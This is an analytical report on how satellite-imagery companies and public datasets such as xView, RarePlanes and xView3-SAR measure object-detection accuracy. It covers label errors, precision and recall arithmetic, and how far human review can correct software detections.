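This happens because false positives offset missed objects in a count. Dividing recall by precision gives the reported count as a share of the true one, since the number of correct detections cancels out. That share is 0.90 for Planet's aircraft and 0.94 for its ships. This may be accurate enough for an analyst to tell whether an airfield is busier than last month, provided the errors stay much the same from image to image. But to tell whether a particular stand holds a tanker aircraft, the analyst has to rely on a single detection, and about one in eight aircraft detections is false.

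Recall was 0.78 for aircraft and 0.84 for ships, but this difference doesn't show that the aircraft detector is weaker. Planet labelled its aircraft training set from SkySat images, which are sharper than Dove images. If it labelled the test set the same way, the test includes aircraft that are barely visible in the Dove image, and missing them lowers the software's recall. The aircraft figure may therefore reflect more accurately how many objects the software misses.

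In 2026 Planet also began to run a detector on board a satellite. Planet (2026) announced that Pelican-4 had photographed an airport at Alice Springs, Australia, on 25 March and found the aircraft within moments, with "80% detection accuracy on raw imagery". That could mean that the software found 80 percent of the aircraft, or that 80 percent of its detections were aircraft. Planet said it was still working to improve both precision and recall. One image of one airport shows that the system runs, but it is too small a sample to establish how accurate the detector is in general.

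### Roads, buildings and changes

Planet's figures for roads and buildings measure agreement with Microsoft's open maps, from which Planet took the labels. If Planet's software correctly marks a warehouse built after Microsoft mapped the area, the test counts it as a false positive. Some of the 19 percent of building detections counted as wrong may therefore have been right. Some real misses will also have gone uncounted because Microsoft's map lacked the same buildings.

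To find new roads and buildings, Planet predicts each pixel's value from its history and compares the prediction with what the satellite records. It expresses the difference as a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations between the two. The company found that most changes with a z-score below 10.5 were false, so it discards all changes below that score. People looked at hundreds of the remaining changes, from more than 100 regions, and judged 94 percent to be real.

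The 94 percent precision figure is the only one Planet has published that comes from people checking reported detections one at a time, which is a good way to measure precision. The company says that recall is difficult to measure because no standard reference dataset exists and any dataset it made would come from the change detector itself. The second reason is too pessimistic, because people could compare old and new images of randomly chosen areas without seeing the software's output and record every new building. This would be slow, since most places have not changed. Without such a dataset, nobody knows how many real changes Planet discarded to reach 94 percent. A stricter z-score limit would probably raise precision further but miss more new roads.

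Planet converts the change product's z-scores into confidence scores from 0.5 to 1, and says most detections score between 0.50 and 0.75. But 94 percent of the checked changes were real, so a customer who took a score of 0.6 to mean a 60 percent chance of a real change would badly underestimate how reliable these detections are.

Planet "strongly" suggests that customers for this product run a trial over their own area. Its specifications for ships and aircraft don't include this advice, though it would be just as good there.

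### Orbital Insight's oil estimates

Orbital Insight's comparison with official oil statistics looks like the strongest validation, because the reference data came from outside the company. The method relies on tanks whose roofs float on the oil. As the oil level falls, the roof sinks and the tank's wall casts a longer shadow on it. The whole wall also casts a shadow on the ground outside. The sun is at the same angle for both, so dividing the length of the inner shadow by that of the outer one gives the empty share of the tank. If the outer shadow is 20 metres long and the inner one is 5, the tank is three-quarters full.

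Orbital Insight added up such readings for the United States and compared the totals with six years of data from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. According to Via Satellite, the estimates closely matched the EIA's weekly reports, but the article does not give the size of the difference.

An estimate can match the national total even if the figures for individual tanks are wrong, just as a count of 45 reported aircraft can be close to the real 50 even if some of the detections are wrong. Suppose the software typically overestimates or underestimates how full a tank is by 10 percentage points. Over 2,100 tanks of equal size, these errors would mostly cancel, and the average would typically be off by only about 0.2 points. That would be reliable enough for a trader who follows national stocks, but not for someone who wants to know whether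 one depot is running out.

The comparison with the EIA is more informative about errors that all the tanks share, because those don't cancel. If the software had read every American tank as too full, the total would have come out too high. But the comparison would reveal this only if Orbital Insight hadn't already used the EIA's figures to adjust its own, which is unclear from the article.

The company then applied the method to China, where it had no official series it trusted. It believed the accuracy was similar because the satellites and the processing were the same. That is a reasonable argument about reading shadows, but an estimate of national stocks also depends on knowing which tanks to count. Orbital Insight said it had identified 2,100 Chinese petroleum reserve tanks, against 500 in the industry's standard database. Perhaps the database was badly incomplete. But if a tenth of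 the 2,100 tanks held something other than crude oil, the total would be roughly a tenth too high, however well the software read the shadows. Oil stored underground or beneath a fixed roof would make the total too low. The American comparison can't rule out either error in China.

None of this applies to Orbital Insight's military products, which had to identify individual objects. The aircraft listing on Amazon's marketplace covers 342 Russian, Chinese and Middle Eastern airfields in 2017, and classifies each aircraft as Fighter, Bomber, Commercial/Passenger or Other. It offers no data sample or refund, and Amazon includes its usual disclaimer that it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of vendors' descriptions. When Orbital Insight launched newer ship, aircraft and vehicle detectors in December 2021, it called them "state-of-the-art" in its SpaceNews announcement and said it had trained them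 on hundreds of thousands of images. It also said it had overcome problems with crowded objects, weather and a lack of variety in the data, again without giving a measured result.

### BlackSky's wording

The figures BlackSky publishes about its detections measure volume and speed. In an article about its use of AI, BlackSky reports that its software detected 29,725 vehicles in 51 seconds in one image of the Circuit de Catalunya, a racetrack in Barcelona. These figures don't show how many of the detections were really vehicles or how many vehicles the software missed. Counting the cars in a few small areas of the image by hand could have given a rough estimate of both.

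The same article says that AI produces consistent results, "removing human bias and reducing false positives". Consistency is an advantage, since software doesn't get tired and two analysts may disagree about the same unclear object. But software trained on people's labels also learns their habitual mistakes and repeats them consistently. BlackSky gives no baseline for the claimed reduction in false positives.

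BlackSky also says that it creates its training data in-house, under a heading that includes "not outsourced". However, its job advertisements mention external labelling teams, which may follow rules that BlackSky's own staff write.

BlackSky (2025) made its most specific claims three weeks after launching its first third-generation satellite. The press release says the company's model "is designed to" tell box trucks from tractor-trailers and tugboats from patrol boats, which describes an intention, not a result. Brian O'Toole, the chief executive, said the model works with "a very high degree of transferability" across BlackSky's older satellites, its new one and other companies' images. This matters because detectors often do worse on images from an unfamiliar camera. BlackSky could easily test the claim by running the model on labelled images from each satellite and comparing recall,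 but the release reports no such test. Three weeks would have left little time to label many images from the new satellite.

The wording became stronger in July 2026, when BlackSky (2026) announced US research contracts under which it would use "proven, high-performance" algorithms to develop target recognition inside a customer's classified workflow. The customer may have tested those algorithms, but the results would probably be classified. A contract to "mature" the technology suggests that the customer doesn't consider it finished.

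The company has been more precise about the quality of its images. Slides by Spaceflight Industries, then BlackSky's parent company, list how it measures image sharpness from pictures of stars and positional accuracy from calibration sites around the world. Sharp, accurately located images help a detector, but neither measurement shows how often the detector is right. BlackSky very likely has figures for detection accuracy too, given what it asks of analysts in its job advertisements, but it doesn't include them on its home page, in its article on AI or in either of these press releases.

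### Firms that disclose more

Capella Space breaks down the accuracy of its aircraft detector by class. The detector searches radar images taken in Spotlight mode, and Capella Space published these results by April 2024:

| Class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopters | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fighters | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Bombers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Civilian aeroplanes | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Heavy military transports | 0.69 | 0.83 |
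| Medium military transports and special-mission aircraft | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Average of the classes | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The average overstates the detector's performance on medium transports, of which it correctly identifies barely half. Capella also states its matching rule, an IoU of 0.25 (looser than the usual 0.5), and gives error margins for its F1 scores.

It also reports an F1 score "by image", apparently the average of separate scores for each image. For bombers this score is 0.49, while the F1 for all bombers pooled together is 0.71. The likely reason is that a few images of crowded airfields contain most of the bombers, and the detector does well on those images. The average by image gives equal weight to images with only one or two bombers, which have little effect on the pooled score. The lower score may be closer to the daily experience of an analyst who opens one image at a time,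 although it is harsh, because missing the only bomber in an image gives a score of zero. Planet's single figures for ships and aircraft could hide a similar gap.

Nearmap explains its test data better than any of the satellite firms. It photographs towns from the air and sells data about roofs, swimming pools and building sites to customers such as insurers. Nearmap says that it draws its test examples from a statistical sample of the regions it covers, weighted towards populated areas, and adds many cases in which its models are least certain. Its labellers look at photographs from several dates and angles. If leaves hide a pool in one photograph but the labellers can see it in an earlier one, Nearmap counts it as an error when the software misses the pool. Planet cannot easily use this method for ships, because they move from day to day.

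Nearmap also lists errors by cause. Its software mistakes landscapers' yards full of rubble and trucks for construction sites, which lowers precision. It also misses the first stage of construction, when a site is just bare earth, which lowers recall. A planning office that wants early warning of illegal building, for instance, can learn from this list that the software is weakest at the first stage.

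Nearmap's *50+ new layers* reports that the F1 score for whether a property has a pool rose from 94 percent with the previous generation of its software to over 98 percent with the sixth. Nearmap's *Why purpose-built AI outperforms generalist models for property intelligence* (2026) reports 98.5 percent on 2,500 hand-labelled American homes, 158 of them with pools. With so few pools, that score implies only about five mistakes, and a handful more would lower it by more than a percentage point. The 2026 report advises buyers to demand precision and recall separately, but gives only the F1 score for Nearmap's own system.

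This is a vendor's study, written to show that Nearmap's product beats general-purpose AI models. A pool in a photograph with pixels of 5 to 7.5 centimetres is also far easier to find than a ship in a 3-metre image. The study is most useful to satellite customers for showing how prevalence affects precision. Nearmap tested 2,500 homes, kept the share with pools at a realistic 6.3 percent, and warned that artificially balanced test sets tend to inflate scores. The size of that effect can be calculated from its results for Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic. The model found 96 percent of the pools with a precision of 64 percent, so it reported about 152 real pools and 85 false ones. If half of the homes had had pools, the same error rates would have produced 1,200 real pools and about 45 false ones, for a precision of 96 percent.

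Planet doesn't say how much empty sea its test images contain. If its staff mainly chose images with ships in them, the precision of 0.89 could fall in the same way when the software searches ocean where ships are rare. A navy also can't work out from precision alone how many false alarms to expect. Planet says it can scan over 10 million square kilometres, and if the software reported one false ship per 10,000 square kilometres, a scan of 10 million would produce 1,000 false ships. The number of false detections per square kilometre would be more useful for planning patrols, but Planet doesn't publish it.

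### A buyer's verdict

These detection figures all come from the companies that sell the products, but one older figure comes from a buyer. In its article on location monitoring, Maxar quoted Brian Bates, a programme manager at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had acquired algorithms through GBDX, DigitalGlobe's online image-analysis platform. Bates said the algorithms were about 70 percent accurate. He called this "pretty good" but said that government work needed something "a lot more authoritative".

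His remark dates from about 2018, and detectors have improved since. It's also unclear from the quotation which objects the agency tested or whether "accuracy" meant precision, recall or something else, so Planet's 0.89 can't be treated as a 19-point improvement. But Bates had no product to sell, and Maxar published his remark on its own blog even though it had one.

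## What do xView and other open datasets reveal about errors in the labels?

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), where Bates worked, also helped create the best-known public test for this kind of software. In 2018 the NGA and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, released xView. It is a set of satellite images in which people drew boxes around about a million objects. The satellite firms keep their labels private, but researchers can download most of xView's and look for mistakes. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) explain in their paper *xView* how they checked the labellers' work and what score it had to reach. Labels that only just reached that score would seriously distort any accuracy figure measured against them.

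### How people labelled and checked the images

The images come from DigitalGlobe's WorldView-3 satellite. They have 0.3-metre pixels and cover more than 1,400 square kilometres. The team cut them into one-square-kilometre *chips* and chose 60 classes of object, from small cars to oil tankers and construction sites.

The labellers worked at a single facility, after training sessions that showed them correct and incorrect labels. Each one marked every object of a general category, such as trucks, and gave the exact type only when sure of it. A labeller who couldn't tell whether something was a pickup truck wrote "truck". The label therefore depends on the labeller's confidence as well as on the vehicle. Two identical pickups can have different labels even when everyone follows the rules, and a detector that calls both of them pickups is marked wrong on one.

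The labels then went through three stages of quality control. In the first, labellers took turns checking each other's boxes for wrong classes, poor fit and duplicates. In the second, supervisors looked for duplicates, invalid labels, boxes outside the image and partly labelled chips. In the third, experts (paper authors and professional imagery analysts) labelled six chips from each batch themselves to create a *gold standard*. A batch passed if the workers' labels had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95 against the gold standard, at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5. Failed batches went back for correction, and the team sent difficult chips to Tomnod, an online crowdsourcing platform. The paper shows examples of images that failed, with objects that the first labellers had marked badly or not at all.

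The experts apparently took their samples four times, as the dataset reached 10, 40, 70 and 100 percent of its final size, for a total of 24 chips, or less than 2 percent of the area. At xView's average density, 24 chips hold about 17,000 objects, which is plenty for judging how well people labelled buildings and small cars but far too few for the rare classes. Sergievskiy and Ponamarev (2019), in *Reduced Focal Loss*, count only about 100 railway vehicles in the dataset, so the gold chips probably held only one or two. If the pass mark applied to all classes together, as it seems to have done, a batch could have passed with every railway vehicle mislabelled.

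### What the pass mark allows

Suppose the gold labels are correct and an area holds 1,000 real objects. A batch that only just passes has correct boxes on 950 of them and misses 50. Those 950 boxes are 75 percent of the batch's boxes, so the batch has about 1,267 boxes, and about 317 of them match no real object.

Suppose a perfect detector, which reports exactly the 1,000 real objects, is scored against these labels. The 50 objects that the labellers missed count as false positives, so its precision is 950 of 1,000, or 0.95. The 317 stray boxes count as objects it missed, so its recall is 950 of 1,267, or 0.75. These are the labellers' precision and recall swapped, because the labels are now the standard. The detector's F1 is 0.84.

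A detector can also do better than perfect by this measure, if it makes the same mistakes as the labellers:

| Detector | True precision | True recall | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports exactly the real objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Makes some mistakes, unrelated to the labellers' | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Reproduces the labels exactly | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

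The detector in the last row is wrong about a quarter of what it reports but still gets a perfect score. No real detector copies its labels this closely, but most learn some of their labellers' habits. Label errors can therefore make a published score too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

These numbers are the worst that the pass mark allows. xView's real labels may be much better, since most batches may have scored well above the mark, but Lam and colleagues don't report the scores. People also made the gold labels, so if an expert overlooked a car that a labeller had found, the labeller's correct box counted as a mistake. This happens easily in a crowded car park, and it may be why the team set a lower pass mark for precision than for recall, though the paper gives no reason.

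If the experts were right, most of the stray boxes would have to be duplicates, boxes around part of an object that already had a box, or boxes around something else entirely. Badly drawn boxes could account for at most about 50 of the 317, because each one also counts as a missed object, and a passing batch can have no more than 50 missed objects in every 1,000.

Lam and colleagues acknowledge that xView's labellers sometimes drew one box around a tight cluster of buildings, despite instructions to box each building separately. They defend this error as representative of real-world data. That is a fair defence for training data, since a useful model has to cope with messy labels, but a poor one for test data, because a detector that correctly finds five huts inside one such box is marked as making five false positives and a miss.

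The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on the errors in a firm's private labels. Planet's software matched 84 percent of the company's ship labels, so at most 16 percent of those labels can be stray boxes that the software didn't reproduce. This limit doesn't cover mistakes that the labellers and the software share.

### The mistakes that researchers noticed

While testing whether artificially sharpening an image helps a detector, Shermeyer and Van Etten found that many objects in xView were "mislabeled or simply missed by labelers" (*The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery*, 2018). They worked at CosmiQ Works, a laboratory of In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. Their examples show boxes of the wrong size around cars, "boat" labels with no boat, and cars with no box at all. The missing boxes raised the number of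 apparent false positives, because the detectors found cars that the labellers hadn't marked. To limit the effect of the labelling errors, the researchers merged the vehicles, aircraft and boats into five broad groups.

*Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) repeats criticism of the class labels. Some ships in xView don't have the label "Maritime Vessel", for instance, and vehicles in car parks only sometimes have the label "Vehicle Lot". The first may not be an error, because a labeller who recognized a tugboat was supposed to label it as a tugboat. But a detector that correctly reports the tugboat as a maritime vessel is still marked wrong.

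The critics showed examples of errors but did not measure an error rate, which would require re-labelling a sample of chips and counting the differences. DSIAC, an information centre of the US Defense Department, says only that the team's method of collecting xView's labels allowed a level of noise in the data.

Penquitt (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a set of ordinary street photographs used in research on self-driving cars. Software flagged suspicious labels, and crowd workers judged them one at a time. Missing and inaccurate labels came to 18 percent. Even the best methods of finding errors missed up to 66 percent of them, so a team that rechecks only the labels its software flags may leave most errors uncorrected.

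*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) sorts the labelling errors in Pascal VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs, by type. It reports 1,835 objects with no box, 1,120 badly placed boxes and only 29 wrong classes in the training images. Missing boxes were especially common for small objects. Nearly everything in a satellite image is small, so the people who labelled xView probably missed many objects too, despite the strict recall requirement. They probably also chose the wrong class far more often than Pascal VOC's labellers did, because dogs and bicycles are easy to tell apart, while a truck with a tank looks much like a truck with a box at 0.3 metres per pixel.

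Wrong labels can also harm the detector during training. Sergievskiy and Ponamarev tried *focal loss*, a popular training method that gives extra weight to the examples that are hardest for the model. A wrongly labelled object looks like a very hard example because the model's correct answer doesn't match the label. On their validation images, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 24.4 percent to 19.0 with focal loss. A version that limited the extra weight on hard examples reached 26.9. The researchers blamed mislabelled objects for part of the drop, which is plausible, but their experiment can't separate the effect of mislabelled objects from that of objects that really are hard to recognize.

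### Why a low score on xView isn't an error rate

Lam and colleagues trained a standard detector on three versions of the xView images. The version with images at several scales produced the best model, with an mAP of 0.259, compared with about 0.15 for the other two. That model did well on airliners and cargo planes, with an average precision of 0.67, but scored below 0.01 on pickup trucks and on huts and tents. Both classes have more than a thousand labels, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the low scores.

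DIUx then ran a public competition on the dataset. The winners, Sergievskiy and Ponamarev, combined seven versions of their detector and scored 29.32 percent on the private test images that decided the result. They had scored 31.74 percent on the public leaderboard, so changing only the test images lowered the score by more than two points.

Later results look surprisingly similar:

| Source | Year | Score on xView | Measure |
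|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues, best of three training sets | 2018 | 25.9% | mAP |
| Sergievskiy and Ponamarev, competition winners | 2018 | 29.3% | mAP, private test images |
| *MTP* (2024) | 2024 | 19.4% | mAP at IoU 0.5 |
| Hurt and colleagues, best of eleven detectors | 2025 | 19.7% | mAP at IoU 0.5 |
| *Combining Transformers and CNNs for Efficient Object Detection in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* | 2025 | 33.0% | Not named in the abstract |

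*MTP* tests a model that its developers first trained on several other satellite-image tasks. Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared eleven detectors published since 2015. *Combining Transformers and CNNs for Efficient Object Detection in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2025) presents a single new design and claims the highest score in the table. The competition's organizers withheld the test labels, and Hurt and colleagues tested on small overlapping tiles cut from the available images. Later scores therefore can't be ranked safely against those of the 2018 winners, and the lower scores from 2024 and 2025 don't mean that detectors got worse.

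mAP gives every class the same weight, so a score of 30 percent does not mean that the detector is wrong 70 percent of the time. Small cars and buildings make up about half of xView's million objects but are only 2 of its 60 classes. A detector with an average precision of 90 percent on those two classes and 20 percent on each of the other 58 would have an mAP of 22 percent, but it would be excellent for a customer who counts cars.

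mAP also depends only on the order in which the detector ranks its detections. Dahan, Diskin and colleagues (2021) point this out in *COFGA*, which describes a competition run by Israel's defence ministry. If a software update halved every confidence score, mAP would stay the same, but a customer whose file includes only detections above 0.3 would receive far fewer of them. Precision and recall at the threshold in use would reveal this change.

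The scoring rules matter even more. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) also trained a detector on xView, but its scoring merged many of the classes into vehicles, aircraft and ships, and accepted any box with an IoU above 0.1. It reports an accuracy of 86 percent for aircraft, 78 for ships and 77 for vehicles. Most of the errors were objects that the detector missed. These rules are so generous that a box of the right size could lie 3.8 metres too far along a 4.7-metre car and still count as a match. But for someone who wants to know whether a harbour contains ships, the 78 percent may be more useful than an mAP that counts a yacht labelled as a motorboat as an error.

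Shermeyer and Van Etten got an mAP of 0.53 with their five merged groups, about twice the original baseline. They then blurred the images to imitate coarser satellites, and at 4.8 metres per pixel the score fell to 0.11. They kept the labels that people had drawn on the sharp images, so the detector was penalised for missing cars that had shrunk to about one pixel.

xView is easier than live use in one respect, because the team checked by hand that the images contained the right objects before including them.

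Label errors probably explain only part of the low scores. Measured against labels that only just meet the pass mark, a perfect detector would have an average precision of about 0.71 (0.95 times 0.75). The best result in the table is less than half of that. The rest of the gap must come mainly from similar classes, small objects and rare types with few examples, unless people labelled the rare classes far worse than the pass mark implies, which remains possible because the gold chips contain so few rare objects.

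### Orbital Insight's search for rare cranes

Orbital Insight gives no accuracy figures for the aircraft detections it sold on Amazon's marketplace, but it published detailed results from a research project on xView. *Using Synthetic Imagery to Train Detection Models of Rare Objects* (2021) describes this work, done for the NGA with Rendered.ai, a company that makes artificial images. The aim was to detect objects with very few labelled examples, a common problem in intelligence work. A new type of missile launcher, for instance, may appear in only a handful of images.

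The team used crane trucks, mobile cranes and tower cranes as stand-ins. To simulate a shortage of examples, they trained on xView's smaller validation set and tested on its larger training set. They also generated more than 500,000 artificial images from 3D models. Labels for such images are exact because the software sets each crane's position. But a detector soon learns to recognize the artificial look instead of the crane, so the team used a second model to restyle the images to resemble xView's.

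| Training images | Crane truck | Tower crane | Mobile crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 10.6% | 9.75% | 3.9% |
| Artificial only | 7.7% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Artificial first, then real | 20.1% | 30.1% | 14.8% |

These are average precision scores. Training on artificial images alone gave better results than training on the small set of real ones for tower and mobile cranes but worse results for crane trucks, so perfect labels weren't enough by themselves. Training on artificial images and then real ones gave the best result for all three.

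That is a real improvement, but the scores are still low. An average precision of 30 percent could mean that the detector found 60 percent of the tower cranes and that half of its detections were false at every stage of the ranking. With the same share of false detections, it would have found only about 30 percent of the mobile cranes. The test was also lenient, because Orbital Insight averaged the scores over IoU thresholds from 0.15 to 0.50, while researchers normally use 0.5 to 0.95. The table also gives the highest score from each kind of training, although repeated runs with the real images differed by several percentage points. The company concluded that the results were "still below what would be required for a deployed system".

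This candour is rare in the firms' publications, and is probably due partly to this being a technical report for a government sponsor. The team deliberately limited the examples used to train this detector, so the results don't show how well Orbital Insight's commercial detectors worked. But they do suggest that customers shouldn't assume a firm will detect rare objects as accurately as common ships or airliners.

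The artificial images removed human error only from the training, because the team still tested on xView's human labels. A few mistakes in those labels matter when a class is rare. If the test images contained 100 labelled tower cranes and 10 of them were really pylons, even a perfect detector couldn't score above 90 percent.

### When a high score limits the label errors

*RarePlanes*, by Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, presents a smaller dataset that contains only aircraft, and detectors score far higher on it. The researchers hired a professional labelling service to mark 14,707 aircraft in 253 WorldView-3 scenes. The labellers clicked on the nose, one wingtip, the tail and the other wingtip of each aircraft, which leaves less room for differences between labellers than drawing a box does. The service checked the labels and then the researchers did, but the researchers don't report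 how many mistakes either check found.

The detector's score gives some idea of how many errors remained. A standard detector that only had to find aircraft, without naming their type, reached an average precision of 96.8 percent at an IoU of 0.5. If 10 percent of the test labels had been random boxes on empty tarmac, the detector could not have matched them, and its score could not have been much above 90 percent. Stray labels of this kind can therefore make up at most about 3 percent of the total. The labellers can't have missed many aircraft at random either, because a good detector would have found them and its measured precision would have fallen.

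This reasoning can't rule out mistakes that the labellers made consistently, such as marking every aircraft-shaped decoy as an aircraft, since the detector would have learned to do the same. The researchers also tested only on image tiles that contained at least one labelled aircraft, so the test left out any tile where the labellers had overlooked the only aircraft. Leaving out empty tiles removed many chances for false positives too, so the score would probably be lower over a whole airfield and its surroundings.

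Hurt and colleagues ran the same eleven detectors on RarePlanes and xView. The best F1 score was 82 percent on RarePlanes, with aircraft sorted into seven types, and 34 percent on xView. Better labels in RarePlanes may account for some of that difference, but RarePlanes also has fewer classes and larger objects, so the effect of label quality can't be separated out.

Dahan and colleagues report that two independent teams of imagery analysts marked vehicles in the aerial photographs of the Israeli defence ministry's dataset, and that experts then corrected mistakes and settled inconsistencies. The paper doesn't include a count of those corrections, which would have shown how often trained analysts make mistakes when marking vehicles.

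### Ships in radar images

People who label ships can check their work against the AIS signals that ships broadcast, as well as against another person's opinion. *xView3-SAR*, a successor to xView for finding illegal fishing, uses AIS in this way. It contains 991 radar scenes from the European Sentinel-1 satellites and about 243,000 labelled objects. Some labels come from Global Fishing Watch's software, which draws on AIS, and others from professional labellers who studied the radar images.

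The labellers had little detail to work from, because each pixel covers 20 metres and a fishing boat may be a single bright dot. They were instructed to separate ships from wind turbines. Turbines usually stand in rows, but ships sometimes anchor in rows too, or even inside a wind farm. They were advised to look for the radar reflections from the turbine blades.

The dataset records this uncertainty by giving each ship label a confidence level. Confidence is high if the software and the labellers both identified a ship. It is medium if only the software did, or if only the labellers did and they were at least fairly sure. It is low if only the labellers did and they chose the option "I am mostly guessing it is a vessel." Of the ship labels, 20 percent have high confidence, 56 percent medium and 24 percent low.

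The two sources agreed on only one ship label in five. This is less serious than it sounds, because all the labels in the training scenes come from AIS, and many of those ships may have medium confidence simply because no labeller gave a second opinion. The low-confidence labels are more worrying, because they were made mostly by guessing and account for almost a quarter of the ships in the reference data.

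For objects that aren't ships, such as oil platforms, 80 percent of labels are high confidence, a much larger share than for ships. But the rule for these objects is weaker. If the object was more than 2 kilometres from shore, the software's output was enough without a person's agreement. The difference between the two percentages therefore doesn't show that platforms are easier to recognize than ships.

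The dataset also leaves a label blank when nobody knows the answer. In the scenes held back for the final scoring, 83 percent of the objects have no label for whether they are fishing vessels, and only a third have a length. This is much better than forcing labellers to guess, but it means that published scores for recognizing fishing vessels cover only the minority of objects that someone could identify. Many of these were presumably broadcasting on AIS, which vessels fishing illegally have good reason to avoid.

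Doubtful labels make it harder to score a detector. Counting the low-confidence ships penalizes the detector for missing things that may not exist, but excluding them removes many of the hardest ships from the test and raises the score. *xView3-SAR* uses only high- and medium-confidence labels when it breaks down the winning models' performance by ship size. That is reasonable, but it means the results describe ships that were relatively easy to confirm.

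The simple starter model that came with the dataset had an F1 of 0.13 close to land, against 0.43 for all detections. Rocks, piers and moored boats make images of this water hard for both software and labellers to interpret. Without another source, such as a harbour master's log, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the detector and how much from the labels.

AIS can't confirm the ships that matter most to a coastguard, those that have switched off their transmitters. In the final scoring scenes, 45 percent of the labels come only from people, and any such ship would be in that group. Its reference label is therefore somebody's reading of a few bright pixels. An analyst reviewing the same detection for a customer would look at the same pixels.

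## How much can a human check improve the results?

A person who reviews a file of detections can remove false ones but can't add a ship that the software missed. Review therefore raises precision but can't raise recall, and it lowers recall when the reviewer rejects real ships.

Planet's own figures for ships over 25 metres in open water imply that for every 1,000 real ships, the software finds 840, misses 160 and reports about 104 that don't exist. A perfect reviewer would delete all 104, raising precision from 0.89 to 1. Recall would stay at 0.84, because deleting false detections doesn't recover any of the 160 missed ships.

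Reviewers reject some true detections and accept some false ones. In rough seas, many false alarms are hard to eliminate even by eye, according to *Vessel detection and classification from spaceborne optical images*, a survey of the research. A reviewer might, for example, accept 95 percent of the true detections and 20 percent of the false ones. These rates are illustrative, since no firm publishes its reviewers' error rates.

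| | Real ships in the file | False detections | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 840 | 104 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Perfect review | 840 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Illustrative reviewer | 798 | 21 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The same calculation works for any detector and reviewer. If the software has precision P and recall R, and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of true detections and a share *b* of false ones, then:

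Precision after review = *a*P ÷ (*a*P + *b*(1 − P))

Recall after review = *a*R

The reviewer in this example removes 83 false detections but also removes 42 real ships. The firm could avoid losing those ships by marking rejected detections instead of deleting them, so that customers who care most about missed ships could still look at them.

### A desk check on Planet images

The closest example comes from Wisconsin, where farms spread manure on snowy fields in winter. The state bars only its largest livestock farms from most of this spreading in February and March. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, describe a trial in which Stanford University's software searched Planet's 3-metre images for dark patches of manure on the snow. Central office staff at the state's Department of Natural Resources screened the 533 detections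 they received at their desks, and local specialists followed up 123 and confirmed 64.

If everything the office screened out was false, as the researchers assumed, the desk check raised precision from 12 percent to 52 percent. Unlike a reviewer of ship detections, the staff could look at summer images of the same field. A dark patch that was also there in July was probably a clump of trees or a building.

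But the assumption looks doubtful. An environmental group was visiting detections in the same trial without screening them first. Of the detections sent to both organizations, the group followed up 24 that the department did not, and it found manure at 8 of them. That share can't be applied to all 410 detections the department didn't follow up, because the sample is small and the group received mainly high-scoring detections. Even if only a tenth of the 410 were real, though, the department would have missed 41 real cases while confirming 64. Its check would have kept only 61 percent of the true detections, compared with 95 percent in the ship example.

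Reviewers can raise recall by searching the whole image again instead of checking only the software's detections. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Local Ecological Knowledge* describes a count of a Cape buffalo herd in drone video. The software produced 2,972 usable tracks. Three people then reviewed the video, and each found between 672 and 688 buffalo that the software had missed, but only one false detection, a zebra. If they had checked only the software's tracks, they would have removed the zebra but left the count nearly 700 too low.

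### When real ships are rare

Suppose the software reports the same 104 false ships in water that holds only 50 real ones. It finds 42 of the 50, so 42 of its 146 detections are correct, a precision of 0.29. After the illustrative reviewer checks the file, it contains 40 real ships and 21 false ones. About a third of the remaining detections are wrong, although the same reviewer's file for busier water was 97 percent correct.

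This happens because a reviewer's confirmation multiplies the odds that a detection is real by *a* ÷ *b*, here 4.75. In the busy water, the odds rise from about 8 to 1 to about 38 to 1. In the emptier water, they start at 0.4 to 1 and reach only 1.9 to 1. A detection labeled "confirmed by an analyst" is therefore much less likely to be real when the object is rare than when it is common.

Military searches often look for very rare objects. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, calculate that a detector with 99 percent accuracy would still make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres of half-metre imagery, because it cuts the image into millions of small overlapping squares and judges each one. They warn that reviewing this many errors would quickly tire analysts.

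One search covered about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China, which contained 16 known missile sites. An earlier detector had produced about 2,100 candidates in the same area, so fewer than 1 in 100 was real. Reviewers checked these candidates in an average of 42 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each. Searching the area without the software would have taken 81 times as long, about 57 hours. The earlier search also found two of the 16 sites, both newer than the rest.

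Human review can make up for a detector's very low precision if reviewers can recognize the object at a glance. A missile site is large and contains a group of launch pads, but a small boat in a Planet image is three pixels long, and a reviewer can't judge it in 1.2 seconds even with practice. A newer detector also helped by cutting the list from about 2,100 candidates to 354. The shorter list still included all 16 known sites, though the detector could have missed sites nobody knew about.

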